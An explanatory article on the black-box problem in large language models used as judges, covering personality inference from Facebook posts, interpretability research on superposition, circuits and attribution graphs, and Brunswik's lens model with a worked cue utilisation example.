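# Why a Large Language Model Reached Its Judgement: The Black-Box Problem and Cue Utilisation Analysis

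## What it means to ask why a language model reached a judgement

A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. People now use these models to judge as well as to write. They have them grade essays, sort job applications, decide which of two documents to believe, or guess what sort of person wrote a message. A judgement here is any rating, classification or choice that a model gives about something its input describes. The judgement is easy to read, but how the model got there from the text is much harder to work out, which is why researchers call the model a black box. Cue utilisation analysis, which psychologists developed for human judges, studies a judge without examining its inner workings. It takes a large number of judgements by one judge and measures how strongly they correlate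 with features of the material, called cues, such as the share of emotion words in a text.

### Personality ratings from Facebook updates

Peters and Matz (2024), in *Large language models can infer psychological dispositions of social media users*, tested whether ChatGPT could infer people's personalities from their Facebook posts. They used the Big Five, the dominant scheme in personality psychology, which scores a person on five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Their data came from MyPersonality, a Facebook application active from 2007 to 2012 that let users take a personality questionnaire and donate their profiles to research. Peters and Matz randomly selected 1,000 adults who had answered all 100 questions and posted at least 200 status updates, and kept each person's latest 200. The updates averaged about 17 words.

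Peters and Matz gave the updates to March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, twenty at a time. They asked for a rating from 1 to 5 on each trait and ended the instruction with "Provide only the numbers." They gave each batch to each model three times and averaged the ratings over rounds and batches. Neither model had any training on the task, a set-up researchers call zero-shot.

The models' ratings correlated with the users' own questionnaire scores at .29 on average (.27 for GPT-3.5, .31 for GPT-4), where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Earlier programs trained specifically to predict personality from Facebook text had reached about .37. For 68 of the users, Facebook friends had also filled in a short questionnaire about them, and the friends' answers correlated with the self-reports at .30. The models and friends seem to have been similarly accurate, though 68 people are too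 few to tell which did better.

On the questionnaire, women scored higher than men on agreeableness and neuroticism. Both models instead rated women higher on openness, conscientiousness, extraversion and agreeableness, and showed no difference on neuroticism. The ratings were also further from the self-reports for men than for women on conscientiousness, agreeableness and neuroticism, though GPT-4's extraversion ratings were further off for women. Peters and Matz conclude that the inferences are less accurate for men. But when they computed the correlations between ratings and self-reports separately for each sex, they found no significant difference. So the models ranked men about as accurately as women, but their estimates of men's scores were further off on three of the five traits.

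Peters and Matz offer two explanations for this and cannot choose between them. The models may have picked up a bias from their training text, or women may reveal more accurate information about themselves online. They write that the pathways by which the models arrive at their judgements "remain unknown". As a first step, they propose a cue utilisation analysis, which would find out which features of the language correlate with the inferred scores and which predict the errors.

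Their paper is slightly inconsistent on this point. In the results, they take the agreement between ChatGPT's ratings and the friends' ratings as a sign that both used similar cues, but in the discussion they say they cannot tell whether the cues were the same. The second position is safer, because two judges can agree while attending to different things. If sociable people write about parties and also use a lot of exclamation marks, a judge who relies on the parties and one who relies on the punctuation will often give the same score.

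Those models are now outdated, and later work has not settled how accurate such ratings are. *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models* (Marengo, Montag and Settanni, 2025) found correlations of only .13 to .23 between self-reports and the combined ratings of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro for 1,214 Italian Facebook users. *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models* (Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) found correlations between −.09 and .16 for GPT-5 mini on 518 interviews. However, *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text* (Wright, Ringwald and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven commercial models, scoring spontaneous streams of thought and daily video diaries, matched or exceeded established benchmarks, such as how closely people's self-ratings usually agree with ratings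 by those who know them.

Some of the disagreement probably comes from the text. Chawota, Speer and colleagues (2026), in *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, found that questions written to draw out a particular trait produced more valid scores than generic ones. That would fit the .38 to .58 that Matšenas, Lello and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Assess Personality?*, obtained from chats built around such questions, although with only 33 participants those figures are imprecise. Training matters too. After Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini (trained it further) on interviews with known questionnaire scores, its ratings of conscientiousness correlated at up to .72 with self-reports in the held-out fifth of the sample.

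Higher accuracy does not by itself show how a model reached its judgement. *Say what's on your mind, and AI can tell*, the University of Michigan's news account of the study by Wright and colleagues, still lists as an open question whether AI and humans rely on the same signals.

### From text to rating

Software first cuts a language model's input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer recalculates the list for every token, using the lists of the tokens before it. The lists at any point in the stack are called the model's internal states.

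Because of this mixing, the same word is represented by different numbers in different contexts. Ringwald, Taxali and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries*, give the example of "I felt stressed", which could indicate a psychological problem if a minor hassle caused the stress, but nothing unusual if the speaker had an important job interview coming up. A program that counts words would score the phrase identically in both cases, whereas a language model can score it differently. This is partly why the model's judgements are useful, and partly why they are hard to trace to particular words.

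Each layer changes the lists according to the model's weights, a fixed set of numbers that can run into the billions in large models. Training sets these weights in two broad stages. First, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large amount of text. Then, in post-training, developers train it further on examples of good answers and on ratings of its own answers, which turns a text predictor into an assistant that complies with an instruction like "Provide only the numbers."

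The final layer produces a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the process again for the next token. A rating of 4 for openness is a token picked in this way. Because the choice usually involves some chance, the same question can get different answers, so Peters and Matz asked each question three times. Agreement between their rounds was high, ranging from .73 for GPT-4's openness ratings to .96 for GPT-3.5's agreeableness ratings.

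### Correlation and regression weight

The correlations above are nearly all Pearson correlations, written *r*. To compute one, express each person's two scores as distances from the average, in standard deviations (the usual measure of spread), multiply the two distances together, and average the products over everybody:

*r* = average of (*z*₁ × *z*₂)

The correlation, *r*, lies between −1 and 1. If *r* is .29, a straight-line fit predicts that a user who scores one standard deviation above average on the questionnaire will get a rating .29 standard deviations above average. Squaring *r* gives the share of the variation in one score that goes with variation in the other, here about 8 per cent. Zhu and colleagues use a rule of thumb that treats values below .3 as weak evidence of agreement, .3 to .5 as moderate and above .5 as stronger.

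A correlation does not show whether scores are too high or too low overall. If a model lowered every man's agreeableness score by half a point, the correlation among men would not change, but their average error could grow considerably. Peters and Matz could therefore find larger errors for men even though the correlations were equal. They could also find that both models rated conscientiousness and agreeableness too low and neuroticism too high across the whole sample, while still ranking people better than chance.

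A regression weight answers a slightly different question, one that involves several cues at once. Suppose an analyst counts, for each Facebook user, the mentions of other people and the exclamation marks, and fits this equation to GPT-4's extraversion ratings:

rating = *a* + *b*₁ × (mentions of people) + *b*₂ × (exclamation marks) + error

The fitting procedure chooses *a*, *b*₁ and *b*₂ to minimise the sum of the squared errors. The regression weight *b*₂ is the average difference in rating between users who differ by one exclamation mark and mention other people equally often. The correlation between exclamation marks and ratings does not adjust for how often users mention other people. If users who mention other people a lot also use a lot of exclamation marks, that correlation can be sizeable even when *b*₂ is near zero.

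The word "weight" has two meanings here. A model's weights are the numbers that produce its ratings, whereas a regression weight such as *b*₂ is not stored anywhere in GPT-4 but is calculated afterwards by an analyst to summarise the ratings.

### Three things "why" can mean

If GPT-4 rates a Facebook user 4 for extraversion and she asks why, she could be asking any of three questions. She might want to know which features of her updates the rating depends on, for example whether it would have been a 3 without the posts about parties or with fewer exclamation marks. She might want to know which internal computation produced the rating, meaning which internal states carried the relevant information, in which layers, and how they raised the probability of the token "4". Or she might want the justification that the model writes when someone asks for one. People easily confuse these questions,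 partly because a human judge who says "I thought she was outgoing because of the parties" seems to answer all three at once. For a language model, it is possible to answer any one of them without answering the other two.

A researcher could learn what the rating depends on without access to the model's internals or an explanation from it. She could delete the posts about parties, submit the rest, and see whether the rating fell. Outsiders have little choice but to study GPT-4 this way, since OpenAI has never published its weights. The analysis that Peters and Matz propose needs only the ratings already collected and some measurements of the text, but it provides weaker evidence. It can show that a feature of the text is associated with ratings across users, whereas deleting posts would show their effect on one user's rating.

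If OpenAI published the weights and every internal state from the run on this user's updates, anyone with enough computing power could repeat the arithmetic and get the same probability for "4". That would be a complete explanation in one sense, but the record would consist of numbers, none of them labelled "parties" or "exclamation marks". It would also contain no reason in words, because the model was never asked for one. Finding out which features of the updates mattered would require analysing the record or running the model again on altered text.

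A stated reason is the easiest kind of explanation to get. If the prompt asks for a short justification instead of saying "Provide only the numbers", the model will write one, perhaps about the user's busy social life. But it produces that sentence token by token through the same layers that produced the rating, and nothing guarantees that the sentence identifies what influenced the rating. Peters and Matz made 60,000 requests for ratings (two models, three rounds and ten batches for each of 1,000 users), and although the instruction ruled out a reason every time, the judgements could still be studied.

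A justification written after the rating cannot have influenced it, but reasoning written first can, because it becomes part of the text from which the model computes the rating. Zhu and colleagues asked GPT-5 mini to reason about emotional tone and linguistic markers before it scored each interview. This barely changed accuracy. The correlation with self-reports went from .158 to .155 for conscientiousness, from .067 to .099 for agreeableness, and stayed at −.092 for extraversion. These correlations cannot show whether the reasoning described what the scores depended on, since individual scores may have shifted in ways that cancel out.

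Agreement between models also leaves the reasons for their judgements unexplained. Marengo and colleagues averaged each model's ratings over two years of posts and found that GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with each other far more than either agreed with the users. Agreement between the models ranged from .58 to .83, depending on the trait. They infer that both models capture similar signals in the posts, which is a reasonable guess, since chance is very unlikely to produce that much agreement. But the agreement does not identify those signals, and two models could respond to the same feature of a text through quite different internal computations.

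Which sense of "why" matters depends on what one wants to find out. Peters and Matz would need to know which features of the updates correlate with the ratings, and whether those features correlate with the questionnaire scores equally well for men and for women, to choose between their two explanations for the larger errors on men. A feature that tracks conscientiousness in women's posts but not in men's would point towards a difference in self-expression, though a model that relied on it for both sexes would also be making a mistake of its own. The lens model, from which cue utilisation takes its name, is based on this comparison between a cue's relation to the truth and its relation to the judgement.

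## Why the internal path to a judgement is hard to recover

People call language models black boxes for several reasons, and a remedy for one may do nothing about the others.

### Kinds of opacity

Burrell (2016), in *How the machine ‘thinks’*, distinguished three forms of opacity in systems that classify and rank, such as spam filters and credit scoring. Companies and states may keep a system secret. Most people lack the technical training to understand it even when they can see it. Machine learning is also opaque in itself, because training adjusts a huge number of quantities at once to fit the data, and the result need not resemble reasoning that a person would follow.

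OpenAI chose the secrecy around GPT-4 and could reverse it. Technical illiteracy matters less here, since experts are puzzled too. Burrell's point about machine learning covers two problems that are worth separating for language models. One is size. The largest model examined in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) has 1.4 billion weights and belongs to Pythia, a family of research models that anyone can download. Reading one weight a second, day and night, would take about 44 years, and commercial models are usually much larger.

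The computation also has no description in human concepts, so even a complete recording of it would consist of unlabelled numbers. Its size alone could be handled with enough time and equipment, since computers routinely follow arithmetic that no person could.

### Superposition

A neuron, or unit, is a place in the network that holds a single number. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains that a single neuron often responds to a mixture of unrelated concepts. This makes it hard to label the recording one neuron at a time by running thousands of texts through the model and seeing which ones make each neuron's number large.

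The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has units by giving each concept its own pattern across units that other concepts also use. Researchers call a concept represented this way a feature. In cue utilisation analysis, "feature" instead means a measured property of the text.

Elhage and colleagues showed how superposition can arise in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). Their toy network compresses a list of features *x* into a shorter list *h*, then reconstructs the original as *y*:

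*h* = *Wx*

*y* = max(0, *W*ᵀ*h* + *b*)

*W* is a table of numbers with one column for each feature, *W*ᵀ is the same table with its rows and columns swapped, and *b* is an offset. Training adjusts *W* and *b* to make *y* as close to *x* as possible.

Suppose such a network has only two units and must store three features of a status update: whether it mentions a party, contains exclamation marks, or complains about work. Two units define a plane, and three arrows of length 1 fit into a plane 120 degrees apart. The arrow for parties is (1, 0), the one for exclamation marks is (−0.5, 0.87), and the one for complaints is (−0.5, −0.87), with *b* at zero. The network stores an update by adding the arrows for the features in it. To look up a feature, it multiplies each number in the stored pair by the matching number in that feature's arrow, adds the two products, and changes any negative result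 to zero.

| The update contains | Stored in the two units | Recovered: party, exclamation marks, complaint |
|---|---|---|
| a party | (1, 0) | 1, 0, 0 |
| exclamation marks | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0, 1, 0 |
| a complaint | (−0.5, −0.87) | 0, 0, 1 |
| a party and exclamation marks | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| all three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one feature is present, the network recovers it perfectly. The other two come out at −0.5, which the last step changes to zero. When two features are present, the network recovers each at half strength. When all three are present, their arrows cancel, and the update looks the same as one that contains none of them.

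Neither unit can be interpreted by itself. The first holds −0.5 for both exclamation marks and a complaint, so an analyst cannot tell them apart from that number alone. A complaint is also spread over both units. An analyst looking for a party neuron would not find one, although the network stores parties without loss as long as they occur alone.

Sharing units is useful when features are sparse, meaning that few are present at the same time. The smallest network in *Toy Models of Superposition* has one unit for two features. It can keep one feature and drop the other, or store them as +1 and −1, in which case it cannot represent both together. The network seems to switch suddenly between these solutions as the features become rarer or more important. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) describes an intermediate state in larger versions of the toy network, in which some features overlap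 and others disappear. So besides representing many properties of its input in overlapping form, a network may fail to represent some properties at all.

These results concern tiny networks. Many people infer that large language models work in the same way, but this is still an inference. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) says only that superposition is thought to be part of the reason neurons mix concepts.

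### Parallel and backup routes

Even a complete list of features would not explain a rating. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that features describe an internal state in isolation, while behaviour comes from interactions between many components across layers. Researchers therefore look for circuits, which are sets of components and the connections between them that can reproduce a particular behaviour without the rest of the network.

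A model often reaches one answer by several routes at once. Lindsey and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024, completes the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". They found one route that goes from Dallas to Texas to Austin and another that goes directly from Dallas to Austin. Similarly, when the model adds 36 and 59, some features push the answer towards roughly the right size, while others encode that 6 plus 9 ends in 5. Ameisen and colleagues found almost no feature that represented the full answer until the last layers.

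Parallel routes make it harder to test what a component does. The natural test is to disable the component and see whether the answer changes, but the answer may stay the same if another route also produces it or takes over when the first one fails. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite earlier evidence of such backup behaviour in language models. If posts about parties raised an extraversion rating to 4 by two routes, blocking either one might leave the rating unchanged. A researcher who tested the routes one at a time could then wrongly conclude that neither mattered.

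### Many circuits for one behaviour

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether only one circuit explanation can pass the standard tests. They trained a network to compute XOR, a function that is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network had two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each, and one output, which made it small enough to check exhaustively.

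A network can compute XOR from simpler steps in more than one way. It could check that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs are not both 1. It could also check for "the first but not the second" and for "the second but not the first", and accept either. Both procedures always give the same output, so the only way to tell which one the network uses is to look inside it.

Méloux and colleagues listed every possible circuit in the network and ran each on its own. They found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. For each of the 85, they then looked for ways to interpret the units as logical operations such as AND and OR, and accepted only those that matched the units' actual values. On average, a circuit had about 536 valid interpretations, or more than 45,000 in total across the 85 circuits.

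They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two candidate procedures and searching for units that could be carrying them out. This stricter test required that changing an intermediate result in the procedure have the same effect on the output as making the corresponding change in the network. Both procedures passed perfectly, and between them they fitted the network in 159 ways.

When Méloux and colleagues widened their networks' hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of explanations they found by starting from circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on more functions at once, up to about four, reduced the number. This gives some hope for language models, which learn many tasks with the same weights. But no network in the size experiment had exactly one circuit interpretation, and choosing the simplest explanation did not single one out either.

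Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that this may not carry over to language models. Nobody can list every circuit in a model with a billion weights, but Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted circuits repeatedly and compared them. They used a copying task, in which the model sees a sequence such as A B C D and later A B C, and has to produce D. They varied how common the tokens were in the training text, and extracted circuits with an algorithm that repeatedly removes the connection with the least effect on the output. They ran the extraction three times for each combination of five Pythia models and five sets of tokens, which gave them 75 circuits.

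The circuits for rare and common tokens looked different, which researchers would ordinarily take as a sign that the model handles them differently. But connections from one circuit generally worked for the other tokens too. In all but the smallest model, the connections that most of the circuits shared were enough to achieve at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. Even repeated runs on equally common tokens gave different circuits. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the differences mostly come from the extraction, because when several connections can do the same job, tiny differences in the input determine which ones the algorithm keeps. As a check, they trained small models to follow two rules that did depend on different components, and the same tests detected the difference.

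This makes the 85 circuits of Méloux and colleagues less alarming, because some of them may be different ways of marking out the same computation. It does less to reduce the number of interpretations, since the same units can be interpreted as carrying out different logical steps. Bayat Makou and colleagues also did not look at features inside components, so their method could miss differences there.

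### Tracing one answer with sparse features

The most ambitious attempts to trace a single answer start by undoing superposition. In the toy example, three features share two units. A second network with three outputs could learn to separate them, one output per feature, as long as its training rewarded keeping most outputs at zero.

Ameisen and colleagues trained such a network, a cross-layer transcoder, for each model they studied. A language model's layers contain two kinds of component. Attention moves information between tokens, and multi-layer perceptrons process information at each token. The transcoder learns to reproduce the output of the perceptrons from a very large set of features, and its training minimises

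reconstruction error + *λ* × penalty for active features

A higher *λ* leaves fewer features active but makes the copy less accurate. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active at a typical token. Its normalised reconstruction error was about 22 per cent. People label a feature by reading the passages that activate it most.

Replacing the perceptrons with the transcoder gives a replacement model. For a smaller, 18-layer research model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on half of the test prompts. To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore add back the transcoder's errors and hold attention fixed as it was in the original run. These corrections make the outputs match exactly, so the match is not evidence that the two models work alike.

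With attention fixed, the effect of one feature on another is the first feature's activity multiplied by the strength of the connection between them, and a feature's total input is the sum of these effects. The researchers can therefore work backwards from the answer through the features that contributed to it. This produces an attribution graph, a diagram that shows features as points and their effects as arrows.

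Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of arrows. The researchers remove the least influential parts. This typically leaves a tenth of the points and reduces what the graph explains by about 20 per cent. They then group related features by hand. For the Dallas prompt, the groups include "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

Because the graph describes the replacement model, it is only a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Dallas features in Claude 3.5 Haiku itself, and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features taken from a prompt about Oakland, it answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the route through Texas exists, but it does not show how much the shortcut contributed.

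### What attribution graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues' impression is that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they note that this is difficult to quantify precisely. Their published examples all come from these successes, and they write that even in these cases the graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

For judgements, the most serious omission is probably attention. Because the method holds attention fixed, it can show that information moved from one token to another but not why. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku when the Second World War ended and offered 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature that responds to text following "(b)", but did not show how the model recognised 1945 as correct. Further work found features that seemed to mark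 the correct option, but much of the mechanism remained conjecture. A model choosing between two documents does the same kind of task, so its graph might be just as unhelpful.

The features leave other gaps in the graph. Whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce appears as an error, and the graph doesn't show what caused it. When Ameisen and colleagues tried a garbled request for malware, almost everything on the garbled words was error. The graphs also show only active features, though inactive ones can matter. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that lead it to say it cannot answer, and familiar names suppress them. Explaining why it answered a question about Michael Jordan requires knowing why those features were inactive.

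Researchers can also mislabel features. Even in addition, where they can check a feature against every pair of numbers, Ameisen and colleagues at first mistook a feature for "6 plus 9" for one that meant "the sum ends in 5". They expect labelling to be harder with vaguer subjects, and personality is surely one of them. Everyone agrees that Texas is the missing step in the Dallas example, but there is no such agreement about what should come between a person's posts and a 4 for extraversion, so it would be harder to know what to look for or to notice a wrong label.

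Later work has filled some of these gaps. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains attention patterns by the features that produce them and adds this information to attribution graphs. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software that lets outsiders draw these graphs for popular open-weight models. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs no replacement model. It extracts a circuit from one run of the original model by identifying the signals that cause attention to connect two tokens.

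Franco and colleagues also found that circuits differ from prompt to prompt. Their circuits for a standard test, in which the model must identify which of two people received something, fell into families, according to Bayat Makou and colleagues. Peters and Matz left open how GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 infer personality in general. Differences between prompts complicate that question, because a trace of one user's rating might not apply to the next user.

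### Representations that a model can put into words

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) look for internal patterns that make a model likely to use a particular word, immediately or later, rather than tracing everything that contributed to one answer. They studied several versions of Claude, mainly Sonnet 4.5.

The Jacobian lens turns any internal state into a ranked list of words. It uses measurements of how a small change to the internal state at each layer affects the final layer, both at the same token and at later ones. Averaging these effects over a thousand prompts removes those specific to one context.

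When the prompt is "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list in the middle layers includes "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model answered 6 instead of 8. On 50 prompts with a similar hidden step, such replacements produced the expected answer 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

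These word patterns accounted for no more than 10 per cent of the variation in internal states at any layer Gurnee and colleagues measured, but they can affect the model's answer far more than the rest of the variation does. In one experiment, the researchers asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and name it, and tried to switch its answer by changing its internal states. Changing only the part of a concept's representation that consists of word patterns, about 6 or 7 per cent of its variation, brought the new answer into the model's top five in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when they changed only the rest.

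Some tasks, however, barely depend on the word patterns. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest patterns at every token across a range of layers, the model could hardly answer questions with a hidden step, but it classified the sentiment of texts about as well as before. It could also still judge whether sentences were grammatical. Both tasks are simple judgements, so a model can apparently make some judgements without much help from the concepts it is ready to name.

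However, the experiment left untouched any word among the ten most likely next tokens. In a sentiment test, "positive" and "negative" would normally be among those ten, so the experiment gives more evidence about the steps before the verdict than about the verdict itself. The lens also covers only concepts named by a single token, and the researchers cannot make sense of some of its word lists. A concept can influence the answer without appearing in the list.

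Gurnee and colleagues cannot predict which tasks will depend on the word patterns. Rating someone's extraversion could resemble sentiment classification, or it could involve a hidden step such as "sociable" that the lens would reveal. They did not test which is the case, and it might differ between a model that reads twenty short updates and one that reads a long interview.

### Is an open-weight model a black box?

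No information is missing from an open-weight model, because anyone can inspect every number in it. Someone might therefore object to calling it a black box. With the weights, a researcher can calculate the exact probability of each rating from 1 to 5 instead of estimating it from repeated requests. She can keep the same version for as long as she likes, record any internal state, change it, and observe what happens. Lindsey and colleagues could run their experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku because they work at Anthropic. Outsiders can do the same only with models whose weights they have.

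The XOR network has only 18 connections, and Méloux and colleagues knew the strength of every one and could try every possible input. They still found more than 45,000 interpretations of it that passed the usual tests. Size adds to the problem in a larger model, but the ambiguity exists even in a small one. Inspection shows exactly what the network computes and rules out any explanation that conflicts with the numbers, but many explanations may remain.

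Whether this matters depends on what the explanation is for. Méloux and colleagues discuss the view that an explanation is good enough if it predicts what a model will do and allows people to control it. They point out that physicists accept two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different entities but make identical predictions. If two circuits both reproduce a model's ratings exactly, with and without the posts about parties, they imply the same effect of those posts on each rating. They may still differ in the steps in between, such as whether the model first represented the user as sociable or went directly from the posts to a rating of 4.

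## Cues, their validity and their use: the lens model

Psychologists who study a doctor's judgement know what information she had and what she concluded, and if she sees enough patients, they can work out how her conclusions vary with the information. They can also ask for her reasons, but her answer is only as good as her knowledge of herself. Researchers can copy an open-weight model, change one part of it and rerun the same case, but psychologists cannot do this with a doctor's brain. *Represented but misread* (2026) points out that researchers can only infer a human judge's use of cues from her judgements, whereas they can also examine a language model's internal states, and can therefore treat the model as two lenses in series.

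### Brunswik's lens

The lens is a metaphor from the psychology of perception. A viewer has to infer the size of a distant object from several imperfect signs, because a small image on the eye can come from a small object or from one that is far away. Psychologists usually credit the lens model to Egon Brunswik, but Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues (2025) write in *Brunswik's Lens Model* that his colleague Fritz Heider introduced the idea, while Brunswik focused on experiments and measurement.

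Brunswik related judgements to cues partly because minds are inaccessible, and partly because he thought psychologists should study the environment as carefully as the person. Cues are unreliable, so even someone who makes the best possible use of them will make mistakes. A psychologist who looks only at the judge may blame her for errors that nobody could have avoided.

*Brunswik's fundamental principle explained* (Scholten, Schumacher and Kelber, 2026) illustrates the model with a tourist in Manhattan who has to estimate the heights of skyscrapers. A building's true height is the criterion, which is what she is trying to judge. She cannot measure it from the street, but she can use cues: the number of floors, how the building compares with its neighbours, and the remembered height of the building she lives in.

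Once the judge has estimated the heights of enough buildings, an analyst can quantify each part of the scheme. Cue validity is how strongly a cue is associated with the criterion, for example the correlation between the number of floors and the true height. Brunswik called this ecological validity, a term that now more often refers to how realistic an experiment is. Cue utilisation is how strongly the cue is associated with the judge's estimates. Achievement is the correlation between her estimates and the true heights. Diagrams of the model put the cues in a column between the criterion and the judgement, with lines running from each cue to both, like rays of light passing through a lens.

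A cue can have validity without utilisation, or the reverse. Suppose the tourist thinks that glass towers are taller than stone ones, but in this part of the city they are not. The material would then correlate with her estimates but not with the true heights. If she never counts floors, the number of floors may have high validity and little utilisation, although it could still correlate with her estimates through other cues that she does use.

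Kenneth Hammond applied the model to clinical judgement in 1955. As Kaufmann and colleagues describe, ten clinical psychologists estimated the IQs of 78 patients from four factors in their responses to the Rorschach inkblot test. Hammond compared the estimates with the patients' scores on a standard IQ test and found a median achievement of .47. He also calculated how each factor correlated with the test scores, with each clinician's estimates, and with the other factors.

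### Policy capturing

Policy capturing covers the judge's side of the lens model. An analyst regresses many judgements by one judge on the cues to estimate how much weight the judge gives each cue. The policy is a regularity in the judgements, and the judge need not be able to state it as a rule.

An employer might use this method to find out what determines its supervisors' pay recommendations. It could give each supervisor descriptions of employees who differ in performance, current salary and outside job offers, ask for a recommended rise for each employee, and run a separate regression for each supervisor. The employer doesn't need to know what rise anyone deserves. Pooling the supervisors' recommendations could be misleading. If half the supervisors reward people with an outside offer and the other half penalise them, the average weight on outside offers may be close to zero.

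For a judge *s* and cues *X*₁, *X*₂ and so on, the regression is

*Y*ₛ = *b*ₛ₁*X*₁ + *b*ₛ₂*X*₂ + … + error

where *Y*ₛ is the judgement. If a criterion is available, the analyst can run the same regression for the environment, *e*, with the criterion *Y*ₑ in place of the judgement:

*Y*ₑ = *b*ₑ₁*X*₁ + *b*ₑ₂*X*₂ + … + error

The two sets of weights, one for the environment and one for the judge, must cover the same cues. Comparing them shows whether the judge gives each cue the right weight. In the skyscraper example, the number of floors might have a large weight in the environment and the material none, while both have a large weight in the tourist's estimates.

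### The lens model equation

In 1964, a series of papers by Hammond, Tucker and others turned this comparison into an equation. Its standard form is

*r*ₐ = *G* *R*ₑ *R*ₛ + *C* √((1 − *R*ₑ²)(1 − *R*ₛ²))

where *r*ₐ is achievement. Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann (2013), in *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, explain the other terms with a study in which physicians looked at biopsy slides from patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer, and estimated how long each patient would survive.

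*R*ₑ, or environmental predictability, is the correlation between the criterion and the predictions of the environment's regression. In this study, it measures how well the slides' characteristics predict actual survival. If *R*ₑ is low, even a physician who weighted these characteristics perfectly would not predict survival well by adding them up.

*R*ₛ, which psychologists call the judge's consistency, measures how well the same characteristics predict the physician's estimates. It is high if she combines them in nearly the same way for every patient.

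*G*, or matching, is the correlation between the predictions of the two regressions. It measures whether the physician's weights are in the right proportions. A physician who gives every characteristic half the ideal weight still has a *G* of 1, because her predicted estimates rise and fall exactly with the predicted survival times.

*C* is the correlation between the errors of the two regressions. It is positive if the physician tends to give higher estimates than her regression predicts for patients who live longer than their slide characteristics predict. She must then be responding to something relevant that the regressions do not capture.

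The equation follows from splitting both the criterion and the judgement into a part that the cues predict and an error. Regression errors are uncorrelated with every cue in the regression, so the error in one cannot correlate with the predicted part of the other. The judgement and the criterion can therefore correlate only through their predicted parts or through their errors. If both are measured in standard deviations, the predicted parts have standard deviations of *R*ₑ and *R*ₛ, and the errors have standard deviations of √(1 − *R*ₑ²) and √(1 − *R*ₛ²). Multiplying the standard deviations of the predicted parts together and by their correlation, *G*, gives the first half of the equation. Doing the same for the errors, with their correlation *C*, gives the second.

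### A worked example

Suppose a judge rates the extraversion of Facebook users from their updates, and an analyst measures two cues, mentions of other people and exclamation marks. The criterion is the user's questionnaire score. For simplicity, assume the two cues are uncorrelated, which is unlikely in real updates. If all scores are standardised, each cue's regression weight then equals its correlation with the variable being predicted.

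| | Mentions of people | Exclamation marks |
|---|---|---|
| Weight in predicting the questionnaire score | .30 | .20 |
| Weight in predicting the judge's rating | .20 | .60 |

The judge relies mostly on exclamation marks, although mentions of people are the better guide. For uncorrelated cues, the terms of the equation are

*R*ₑ = √(.30² + .20²) = .36

*R*ₛ = √(.20² + .60²) = .63

*G* = (.30 × .20 + .20 × .60) / (.36 × .63) = .79

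If *C* is zero, achievement is .79 × .36 × .63 = .18. Exclamation marks contribute .12 of this (.20 × .60) and mentions of people .06 (.30 × .20), so most of the judge's accuracy comes from the less valid cue.

The equation also shows how much the judge could gain from each kind of improvement.

| Change | Achievement |
|---|---|
| None | .18 |
| Weights in the ideal proportions (*G* = 1) | .23 |
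| Perfectly consistent use of the present weights (*R*ₛ = 1) | .28 |
| Both | .36 |

The judge would gain more from applying the current policy consistently than from adopting a better one. Even with both improvements, achievement cannot exceed .36 while *C* is zero, because these two cues predict extraversion no better than that.

Judges can have the same achievement for different reasons. One who was perfectly consistent but had a *G* of .50 would also score .18, and would need to weight the cues differently to improve. *The effect of improving task representativeness on capturing nurses’ risk assessment judgements* uses the equation to diagnose judgements in this way. Nurses judged patients' risk less accurately from physical simulations than from written cases. They were about as consistent with both, but *G* was lower for the simulations, which means that their use of vital signs corresponded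 less closely to how those signs relate to the outcome.

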